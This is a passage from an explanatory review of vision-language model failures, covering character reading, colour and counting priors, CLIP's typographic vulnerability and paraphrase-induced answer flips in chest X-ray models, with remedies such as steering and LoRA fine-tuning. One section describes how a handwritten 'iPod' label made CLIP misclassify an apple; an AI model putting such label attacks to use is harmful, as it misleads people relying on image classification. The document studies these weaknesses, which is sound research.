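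Their remedy uses such a layer and needs no further training. It uses the model's own attention to estimate where the text is, finds the layer that attends to that area most, and mixes 10% of that layer's internal numbers with 90% of the last layer's before the model picks a token. The score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 46.5 to 50.6 for Mini-Monkey, but only from 27.9 to 28.5 for LLaVA-NeXT. Results on ordinary reading tests stayed the same or improved slightly. Using the chosen layer's numbers alone made results much worse, so that layer doesn't contain the right answer in a form the model can use directly. The gains suggest that attention to the text matters, but they close only about a tenth of the gap to human performance.

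### Leaving unreadable characters blank

Sometimes the correct reading isn't in the image. Suppose a coffee stain completely covers the third digit of invoice number 5821. Under character error rate (CER), a blank counts as one error, while a guess counts as one error if it is wrong and none if it is right. Leaving a gap therefore never scores better than guessing when a model is trained or judged this way.

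He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the scoring in *Seeing is Believing?*. Their test, KIE-HVQA, has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and other documents with blurred or covered text. KIE stands for key information extraction, such as finding the total on a receipt. A model should transcribe clear characters and damaged ones that a person could still recognise, but leave a space for any that nobody could read. Under this scoring, the correct answer for the stained invoice is "58 1".

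The researchers, at ByteDance, first fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters on worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward combines separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear ones and the final text, each based on

similarity = 1 − (edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

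For the stained invoice, "58 1" gets a similarity of 1. Filling in the missing digit gets 0.75, whether the guess is wrong ("5871") or happens to be right ("5821"), so guessing no longer raises the score.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| ByteDance model, fine-tuned | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
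| ByteDance model, with reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

After fine-tuning, before it received any reward for leaving blanks, the model already led GPT-4o by about 22 points. Reinforcement learning raised the lead to 28. When the researchers rewarded the model only for clear characters, its score for unclear ones was 44.15 instead of 61.34.

The model's lead probably overstates how much better it reads. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on perfectly clear characters, yet it answered 163 of 200 ordinary questions of this kind correctly. GPT-4o may have lost many points because it hadn't learned the test's unusual answer format. The model's improvement over its starting point is also uncertain, because the paper gives identical results for the small and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which looks like a copying error.

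The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On three sets of questions, the trained model got 180, 179 and 183 right, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original. It may still leave too many gaps in damaged documents, just as Ahmed and colleagues' models declined too many valid images. The score for clear characters doesn't show whether this happens, because a needless blank and a misread character lower it equally.

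## Pictures that contradict what is usual

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to detect the blue, or may have detected it and still given the usual colour. In terms of the odds rule, the evidence was too weak in the first case and the prior was too strong in the second. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. The difference matters for fixing the model, because a better vision encoder helps only if the blue was lost before it reached the language model.

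### Image pairs that CLIP represents almost alike

The argument that models fail to see what is in the picture rests largely on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Most open vision-language models used it in 2023. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that look clearly different but that CLIP represents with nearly the same numbers. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A pair qualified if its cosine was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

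The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so random guessing gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing. A language prior can't explain much of the models' poor performance, because dogs, for example, have no usual direction to face.

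Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP (correlations above 0.7). They may have inherited CLIP's weaknesses, or some kinds of question may be hard for any system.

The researchers also fed visual tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2 to the original LLaVA, which raised its score from 5.5% to 16.7%. A model that gives the same answer for both images scores 0%, while one that guesses at random scores 25%, so a rise within that range doesn't prove that the model's visual processing improved. LLaVA-1.5, with a newer language model and more training data, reached 24.7% without DINOv2. Adding DINOv2 raised that by only 3.3 points.

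Newer encoders did better, but not on everything. Tong and colleagues tested encoders alone by having them match two images with two descriptions, using 15 pairs of each kind. The original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right, SigLIP 37.8%, and the best encoder, DFN, 39.3%. The gains were clearest for colour and for an object's state. No encoder got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right. These results describe encoders available by early 2024, and some of the evidence for the opposite view comes from models built on SigLIP.

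### Reading the competing answers layer by layer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that models usually do register the unusual colour. Their ten models, all open and by now old, saw 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. The researchers followed the competition between the two colours like this:

1. At every layer, they take the internal numbers at the last position in the sequence, where the model will pick its next word.
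2. They put these numbers through the model's own final step, as if it had to answer at that layer.
3. They record the best score for "blue" and for "yellow" among six written forms of each word.
4. They look for the crossover, the layer at which "blue" moves ahead and stays there for at least one more layer.

The average crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, the colour in the image prevailed in 58% of cases for InternVL2 and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. Most answers therefore followed the picture, and the dispute is about those that did not.

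The models' internal numbers differed about as much between a blue and a yellow banana when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly, which suggests that poor vision didn't cause those failures. On average, the difference for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large as for wrong ones. Simple classifiers could also detect the visual difference a tenth of the way through the seven smaller models, and were about equally confident whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

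This is good evidence against complete blindness, at least for something as large as a banana's colour. But the researchers acknowledge that the classifiers may have used features that accompany the colour, possibly including traces of the recolouring. A classifier trained for one task also shows only that information is present, not that the rest of the model can use it. The researchers report that the final gap between the two words' scores predicts success, but this is nearly true by definition, because the model succeeds when the image's colour has the higher final score.

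### Changing the internal numbers

To test whether these layers affect the answer, the researchers used activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another. They saved the numbers at one layer while the model processed a picture of a yellow banana, then swapped them in at the same layer while it processed the blue banana. In nine models, with 100 pictures each, this changed the answer from the image's colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. Swapping only the visual tokens changed it in 51% to 84% of cases, while swapping only the text tokens changed it in at most 2%.

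The models were therefore still using the visual tokens at that depth, but this doesn't explain why they sometimes fail. Inserting numbers from a yellow banana is much like showing the model a yellow banana halfway through its processing, and "yellow" is then the right answer. The researchers stress that no answer changed in the opposite direction, but nothing they inserted favoured blue. A better test of whether the prior overrules the image would start with the failures, weaken the prior and check whether "blue" emerges.

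Their steering experiments come closer to this. They averaged a model's internal numbers over pictures with unusual colours, subtracted the average for normal pictures, and added the difference to every token. In a variant, they adjusted only selected components of the numbers. The table gives the better method for each model on 293 pictures, with the counts of errors worked out from the reported accuracies:

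| Model | Wrong before steering | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 41 | 6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 34 | 11 | 1 |

Steering left more than two-thirds of the errors in place, even at the best of five layers. It worked best in early layers and hardly at all at InternVL2's crossover. The researchers think this is because the answer is not yet decided in the early layers. However, strengthening the visual signal early would also help if that signal had been too weak, so the result fits both explanations. InternVL2's accuracy before steering was 83.6%, far above its 58% in the layer-by-layer analysis, so the two parts of the study probably score answers differently.

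The colour results mostly stayed the same when the researchers reworded the question. In three of the smaller models, an average of 93.9% of outcomes matched those for the original question. InternVL2-26B was less consistent. It followed the image in 55% to 57% of cases when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% for other wordings.

Answers to questions about size were much less reliable. The pictures reverse the usual sizes of two objects, and the standard question is "Which is bigger?" When the researchers asked "Which is smaller?", agreement with the original results was only 48% to 54%, close to chance. Unlike the colour rewordings, this change reverses the meaning of the question, so a model that compares the objects should always switch its answer, while a model that ignores the new word should never switch. Agreement of about half fits neither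 pattern and suggests that the models had no stable way of comparing sizes, although the researchers suspect keyword matching. If the models couldn't compare sizes reliably, it makes little sense to say that a prior overruled the comparison.

### Counting legs and stripes

Counting is a harder test than naming a colour, because one extra leg or stripe takes up little of the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators and drawing software to give birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, add a stripe to the Adidas logo, and remove pieces from chessboards. People checked the generated pictures and rejected unclear ones. The researchers asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

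The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five identified and counted correctly in a set of unaltered pictures. Their average results on the altered ones were very different:

| What the models counted | Correct | Expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
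| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The paper's overall accuracy of 17.05% also includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored close to chance. Without those questions, the average is 11.4%. Tripling the width of the images raised accuracy by only about three points, so low resolution wasn't the main problem.

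Unlike the other subjects, the grids have patterns that the researchers invented, so the models can't have learned in training how many marks to expect in a cell. They still often gave the number that would fit the neighbouring cells. An expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from the language prior.

People make similar errors when the evidence is weak. After seeing an altered animal for 0.2 seconds, they counted correctly half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, they were right 94% of the time.

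Vo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activations of a small LLaVA-OneVision model with a SigLIP encoder to find where it loses information about an extra leg. The classifiers distinguished five-legged mammals from four-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy using the encoder's output and 89.1% using the last layer of the language model. But the model itself answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

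This is weaker evidence of overruling than it looks, for two reasons. The normal animals came straight from the image generator, while the five-legged ones went through another round of editing, so the classifier may have learned to detect the editing. The model was also only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, while a classifier reached 99.4%. Rectangles have no usual number, so a model can fail to use visual information even when there is no familiar answer to overrule it.

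Removing the background gives a similarly mixed result. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. But other wrong answers rose from 7.3% to 26.7%, offsetting about half of the drop in expected answers.

The effect was even stronger in an experiment with o4-mini. The researchers showed it labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of its answers were correct, so it still couldn't count the legs even with the expectation largely gone. GPT-4.1 answered 61% correctly with the same help, though it may have copied "five" from the example, which was the right answer for three-quarters of the animals.

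Some models did much better because their developers had trained them to point to objects. Molmo-72B counted 90% of the altered animals correctly when it pointed to the legs, compared with 49% overall. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, got 74% right, but it scored 0% on the patterned grids. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training on drawn animals with varying numbers of legs raised two Qwen2.5-VL models from 0% to between 22% and 35% on Vo and colleagues' animals, with smaller and less consistent gains on other subjects.

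### Newer models

Vo and colleagues later ran their test on Grok-4, which scored 17.7%, and GPT-5, which scored 30.7%. GPT-5 got 85% of the chess questions right but less than 5% of those about legs.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It uses 554 pairs of generated pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. On average, the models answered correctly for 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 did best of the models on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

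These figures don't show how far models have improved since Vo and colleagues' study, because the two tests differed. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models four answers to choose from and made some larger changes to the pictures, such as adding two extra tails. They also switched off the models' reasoning for the main test.

Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. Models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time for pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% for pictures with a part added. The encoder can represent an extra leg, but where a leg is missing it has only background to represent.

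The researchers tried four ways of making models rely more on the image:

| Change | Models tested | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

The attention result is a best case, because the researchers marked the relevant parts by hand and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Even so, the improvement closed less than a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models have the visual evidence but underuse it, though gains this small support that explanation for only a minority of the errors.

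Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture is enough to trigger the expectation. The researchers infer that the knowledge must come from the vision side, but a model could recognise the parrot and then use what it learned from text about how many legs parrots have.

The two studies found different effects of model size. In Vo and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected but wrong answer more often with 72 billion parameters (67.9%) than with 7 billion (52.6%). Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models were less biased in every family they compared except Gemma 3. The studies differ in both models and tests, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a new large model.

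### Written labels that override objects

A picture can also mislead a model when the object in it is normal. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found that some units in a version of CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to related words or symbols. This made the model easy to fool. *The Decoder* reported that it classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI attributed the weakness to the abstract way CLIP represents concepts.

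Neither explanation of the blue banana fits this case. The encoder read the word correctly, unlike the models that misread signs with meaningless words, and there was no language model to override it. CLIP on its own only scores how well an image matches each caption on a list. The note and the apple were both evidence about what was in the picture, and the note counted for more. If the list has no caption such as "an apple with a note on it", CLIP's scores can't show that it detected both.

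A model that answers in words can describe the apple and the note separately, so the 2021 result doesn't directly apply to it. A written name can still bias a model toward the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%.

### What "pattern matching" predicts

People often explain errors like these by saying that the models are only matching patterns. For altered counts, this explanation is useful because it predicts which wrong answer a model will give, namely the usual number. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, 77% of the errors on altered pictures were that number. The explanation also predicts that hiding the rest of a familiar animal should help, and doing so helped slightly.

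The idea that models err when a picture contradicts what is usual doesn't predict CLIP's trouble with left and right, since neither direction is more usual than the other. It fits the "iPod" label only if we also know that CLIP represents names and objects in similar ways. It also can't explain why GPT-5 counted chess pieces much better than legs, even though both have a familiar number. Qwen2-VL followed the image for 75% of the oddly coloured objects, but its successor of the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counted the legs correctly on only 0.2% of the altered animals.

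A model uses learned patterns when it correctly counts five legs as well as when it miscounts them. To predict an error, we need to know how strongly the picture suggests a particular answer and how well the model can use the detail that contradicts it. Weakening the expectation wasn't enough to correct o4-mini's answer, because the model still couldn't count the legs.

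## Chest X-ray questions whose answers change with the wording

A doctor might ask a model "Is there a pneumothorax?" or "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" and expect the same answer to both. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measures how often medical vision-language models contradict themselves on such questions. Its test set has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The questions have an average of 3.5 rewordings each, which gives 92,856 question–paraphrase pairs.

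GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. This rules out rewordings that should change the answer, such as replacing "Which is bigger?" with "Which is smaller?" Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 500 pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of them (91.6%). The researchers acknowledge that the pairs still need a formal human review.

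In one example pair, "collapsed lung" is used for pneumothorax, which is air around the lung. In another, "lung collapse" is used for atelectasis, in which lung tissue loses its air. A model that changes its answer between the two wordings in such a pair may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

### What a flip rate counts

PSF-Med defines a flip for each question:

flip(q) = 1 if the answer to at least one paraphrase differs from the answer to the original, otherwise 0

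The flip rate is the average over all questions. In this invented example, a model answers five wordings of one question about the same X-ray:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a pleural effusion? (original) | Yes |
| Is pleural fluid present? | No |
| Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | Yes |
| Can a pleural effusion be identified? | No |
| Does the image show a pleural effusion? | Yes |

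Two of the four paraphrases got a different answer from the original, so the flip rate per paraphrase is 50%. The question as a whole counts as flipped, so the rate per question is 1 out of 1, or 100%. Comparing all five wordings with each other gives ten pairs, six of which disagree, so the rate per pair is 60%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, since the same five answers produce all three figures.

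The rate per question also rises with the number of paraphrases. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, it was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% for those with five. The rate per paraphrase was 4.8%. If flips were independent, 21.8% of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one (1 − 0.952⁵). The actual figure is lower, which suggests that flips cluster on certain questions.

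### Ruling out random variation

Random sampling of words can also cause flips. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise, two answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A test that doesn't account for this would report a 32% flip rate even if the wording had no effect.

Researchers usually control for random variation by turning sampling off, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for the models they ran themselves and used deterministic settings for the commercial ones. They also point out that the high "self-consistency" reported for CheXOne, a chest X-ray model, measures only whether answers stay the same under repeated sampling. A model that scores well on this measure could still change its answer whenever someone rewords the question.

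Turning sampling off hides smaller effects. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55. The most likely answer is still "yes", so the test finds no change, but a product that samples would answer "no" 45% of the time. Researchers can detect this by comparing the probabilities. If they can't see them, they can ask each wording many times with sampling on and check whether answers vary more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

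### Flip rates by model

The paper gives two sets of flip rates for the X-rays from Boston, with different denominators:

| Model | Per paraphrase | Per question |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | 35.9% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 55.1% |

If both rates were measured on the same questions, the rate per question should not normally be lower than the rate per paraphrase, but it is lower for two of these models. So the columns probably come from different versions of the test set, and the second version may predate GPT-5-mini's filtering. The choice of column matters because MedGemma-27B is less consistent than MedGemma-4B in the first column but more consistent in the second.

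The general-purpose models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed their answers, for 19.3% and 22.8% of paraphrases respectively, but the researchers tested them only on the 500 questions where other models had changed their answers most often.

Small changes in phrasing changed answers more often than synonyms did. Substitutions such as replacing "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart" changed 6% to 8% of answers, while rewording "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to 35%.

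A model can have a low flip rate and still get most answers wrong. On hard questions about the Spanish X-rays, GPT-5-mini had a flip rate of only 8.7% but an accuracy of 5.6%. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. A model could score this badly if nearly all the correct answers were "yes" and it nearly always said "no".

### Consistent answers without the X-ray

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a flip rate of zero and doesn't need the X-ray. To check for less extreme versions of this, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a form of image-removal test, in which they replaced each X-ray with a blank image. They also tried swapping in another patient's X-ray. These results are for questions about whether a finding is present, with flip rates per question:

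| Model | Flip rate, real X-ray | Flip rate, blank image | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.2% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 44.3% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B answered reworded questions more consistently with a blank image than MedGemma-4B did with the real X-ray. The larger model's answers to blank images could come only from its language prior, so consistency alone can't show that a model used the image.

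The researchers also describe a trade-off, in which models that rely more on the image are more sensitive to phrasing. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from only three models and one of them, CheXagent, doesn't fit. It relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B but flipped more often. In the paper's other set of flip rates, MedGemma-27B isn't more consistent than MedGemma-4B on the Boston X-rays. Another result is also evidence against the trade-off. On 200 Spanish X-rays with findings marked by radiologists, models gave the marked area 8.4% of their attention when their answer flipped and 14.2% when it didn't.

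Giving the same answer for a blank image also doesn't prove that a model ignored the real one. If 85% of the correct answers are "no" and a model says "no" to every blank image, its answers will match 85% of the time even if it reads every X-ray perfectly. MedGemma-27B was the most accurate of the three models, at 74.8%. Reporting accuracy separately for X-rays with and without a finding would show more clearly whether it can tell them apart.

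### A feature that responds to phrasing

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside MedGemma-4B when it flips. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list, with nearly all entries zero. Each entry, called a feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined 158 clear flips at layer 17 of 34 and found that Feature 3818 often changed a lot between the two wordings.

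Their main example is in a second paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model's scores for "Is there pleural effusion?" gave odds of about 6,300:1 for "yes". For "Is pleural fluid present?" they gave about 1.9:1 for "no", and Feature 3818 rose from 0 to 268. The rewording reversed an answer that had looked almost certain, whereas the answer in the first section's invented X-ray example had nearly even odds to begin with.

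Subtracting the feature's change from the model's internal numbers restored the "yes", with odds of about 7:1. Across all 158 flips, the same subtraction recovered an average of 44.8% of the change in the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, and reversed the flip in 23 cases. The feature is therefore only part of the cause of the flips.

It is less clear what the feature represents. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan say it responds to formal language and report values of 0 to 50 for the casual "Does this show X?". In the second paper, they say it separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out, and report a value of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?". Neither description explains the pleural effusion example, where both wordings are fairly formal and both ask whether fluid is present.

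Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing a control feature of similar strength had almost no effect. A simpler remedy, rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before the model receives it, lowered the flip rate to 12.4% and accuracy to 77.6%. With sampling off, identical questions get the same answer, so the remaining flips presumably came from wordings that the software failed to convert.

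### Fine-tuning MedGemma-4B

The second paper's remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Here there were 4.4 million, about 0.1% of the total, in layers 15 to 19. The researchers trained them on 500 question–paraphrase pairs to reduce this loss:

loss = ½ [D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p)] + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)]

Here p is the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the original question, p′ is the same for the paraphrase, and y is the correct answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first bracket therefore penalises disagreement between the two wordings, and the second penalises giving the correct answer a low probability. The weight λ was 1. In these invented examples, the correct answer is "yes":

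| Probability of "yes" for the two wordings | Disagreement | Inaccuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Without the second bracket, the last two rows would score equally well, even though one model is consistently wrong. When the researchers trained with the first bracket alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

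Rewarding agreement doesn't always have this effect. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on agreement alone also improved accuracy. Its paired questions, such as "Has the batter hit the ball?" and "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?", can need different answers. Repeating one answer wouldn't satisfy such a pair, which may be why the model didn't collapse.

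With both brackets, the fine-tuning reduced flips in every test:

| Test | Flip rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 158 questions | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| Spain, 250 questions, half "yes" | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% |
| Boston, full set (per paraphrase) | 6.7% → 4.2% | 88.3% → 89.9% |
| Spain, full set (per paraphrase) | 13.1% → 7.5% | 59.0% → 82.1% |

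The first two rows are from the fine-tuning paper and the others from *PSF-Med*, which tested a version of MedGemma-4B with LoRA in the same layers. In the first row, flips fell from 23 to 7 and correct answers from 133 to 130. The drop in accuracy isn't statistically significant, but with so few questions the true change could be anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6. The larger Boston test suggests little or no loss.

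The 23-point gain on the full Spanish set is probably misleading. The gain was only 3 points on the balanced Spanish questions, so fine-tuning may mostly have made the model more likely to answer "yes", which is usually correct in the full set. A blank-image test of the fine-tuned model would help show whether it also relies less on the X-ray, but the main results don't include one.

The researchers chose to train layers 15 to 19 because Feature 3818 is at layer 17. On a separate set of questions, training layers 0 to 10 reduced the average difference between the scores for the two wordings by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19. Locating the feature helped explain the flips, but it didn't identify the best layers to train to correct them.

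*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no labelled answers. For each question, it briefly adjusts the model's weights to bring the answers to several rewordings closer together. This raised Qwen2-VL's consistency from 65.8% to 93.6% but its accuracy only from 66.7% to 72.1%, so many of the answers that now agreed were still wrong.

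### The same accuracy with different answers

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions in two wordings (the numbers are invented):

| | Right with the second wording | Wrong with the second wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the first wording | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Wrong with the first wording | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

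Accuracy is 75% both times, but at least 20 answers changed. If the questions have more than two options, the model may also have switched between wrong answers on the 15 questions it got wrong twice.

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models and one text-only model on multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, which are scans of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions made no detectable difference to any model's accuracy, but the models answered 8% to 23% of the questions differently. When the researchers also changed the sentence introducing the question, the share rose to 25%. Their description of the method doesn't mention whether sampling was turned off, so some of these changes may be random.

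Another test examined whether the answers depended on the slides. SlideChat, a model built to answer questions about whole slides, got 74.82% of 1,227 questions right with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. Giving it the wrong slide made no detectable difference either. Another model, WSI-LLaVA, lost a few percentage points of accuracy.

SlideChat could answer without the slide because of its training. Before any training on pathology slides, its underlying language model scored 43.52% from the text alone, hardly better than the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. The other 31 points of SlideChat's score without the slide therefore came from patterns in its training questions and answers. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option, SlideChat's accuracy fell below 40.7%, so it usually failed to reject the remaining wrong options.

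SlideChat was the most stable of the four systems under rewording, but it hardly used the slides. Its results, like MedGemma-27B's, show why a flip rate should be reported with a test of whether the model uses the image. Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluations of pathology models report results without the slide and with the wrong slide, as well as flip rates under paraphrase.

Translation can expose a similar gap. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, gave models true and false statements about photos from the Middle East and North Africa, in English and several varieties of Arabic. In dialectal Arabic, the model AIN accepted 97% of the true statements, but for 79% of the photos where it did so, it also accepted at least one false statement. Models generally accepted more false statements in Arabic than in English, even when their accuracy on the true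 ones stayed high.

### Small changes to ordinary photographs

Models have similar problems with everyday photos. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) reworded questions about such photos and also made small changes to the photos themselves, with sampling off. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left changed the answer to "no", and so did rewording the question. The shift moves every patch boundary relative to the butterflies, which may partly explain its effect.

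As with paraphrases, the rate depends on whether you count altered copies or original photos. Shifting the photos by up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer for 8% of the altered copies, but 19% of the photos had at least one copy that changed the answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Both models are old as of 2026.

Stable answers were more often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. About two-thirds of its answers stayed the same through all the rewordings, and 85% of those were right, which implies that about 66% of the rest were right. Among answers that also stayed the same through translation and every change to the photo, 91% were right.

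Consistency is better evidence here than in the pathology test because the benchmark, NaturalBench, pairs each question with two photos that have opposite answers. A model therefore can't infer the answer from the wording alone.

The researchers also used the stability of small open models' answers to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct. Their method identified 40% of the correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were correct. Using Gemini's own confidence instead identified only 21% of them with the same reliability.

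### Putting the question before or after the image

An answer can change even when the question's wording and the image stay exactly the same. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, moved the question from after the image to before it, again with sampling off. They scored NaturalBench in groups of four image–question combinations and counted a group as correct only if all four answers were right:

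| Model | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% |

This strict scoring magnifies the differences. On POPE, which scores each question separately, Qwen3-VL scored only 2.1 points higher when the question came last. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first, so it would have appeared perfectly consistent in a paraphrase test run in that order.

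When the question came before the image, Qwen3-VL's visual tokens shifted towards concepts in the question, which might be expected to help the model answer. But this order also put hundreds of visual tokens between the question and the answer, and the model gave the question less than half as much attention when it answered.

To test whether this attention mattered, they blocked the answer's direct access to the question. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the question came last and didn't fall when it came first. When they blocked access to the image instead, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the question came first and didn't fall when it came last. This is good evidence that the order changes which input the answer draws on. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the accuracy gap, because the two orders scored almost the same (57.6% and 58.8%) on the 250 questions used for this experiment.

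Putting the question both before and after the image makes the prompt only about 1% longer. On NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL scored 35.0% with this method, the same as with the question only at the end. On Winoground, a test of matching similar captions to the right pictures, the method raised its score from 31.8% to 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL, however, recovered its full accuracy only when the researchers repeated the image too, which nearly doubles the length of the prompt.

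## A misidentified news photograph and how one error leads to the next

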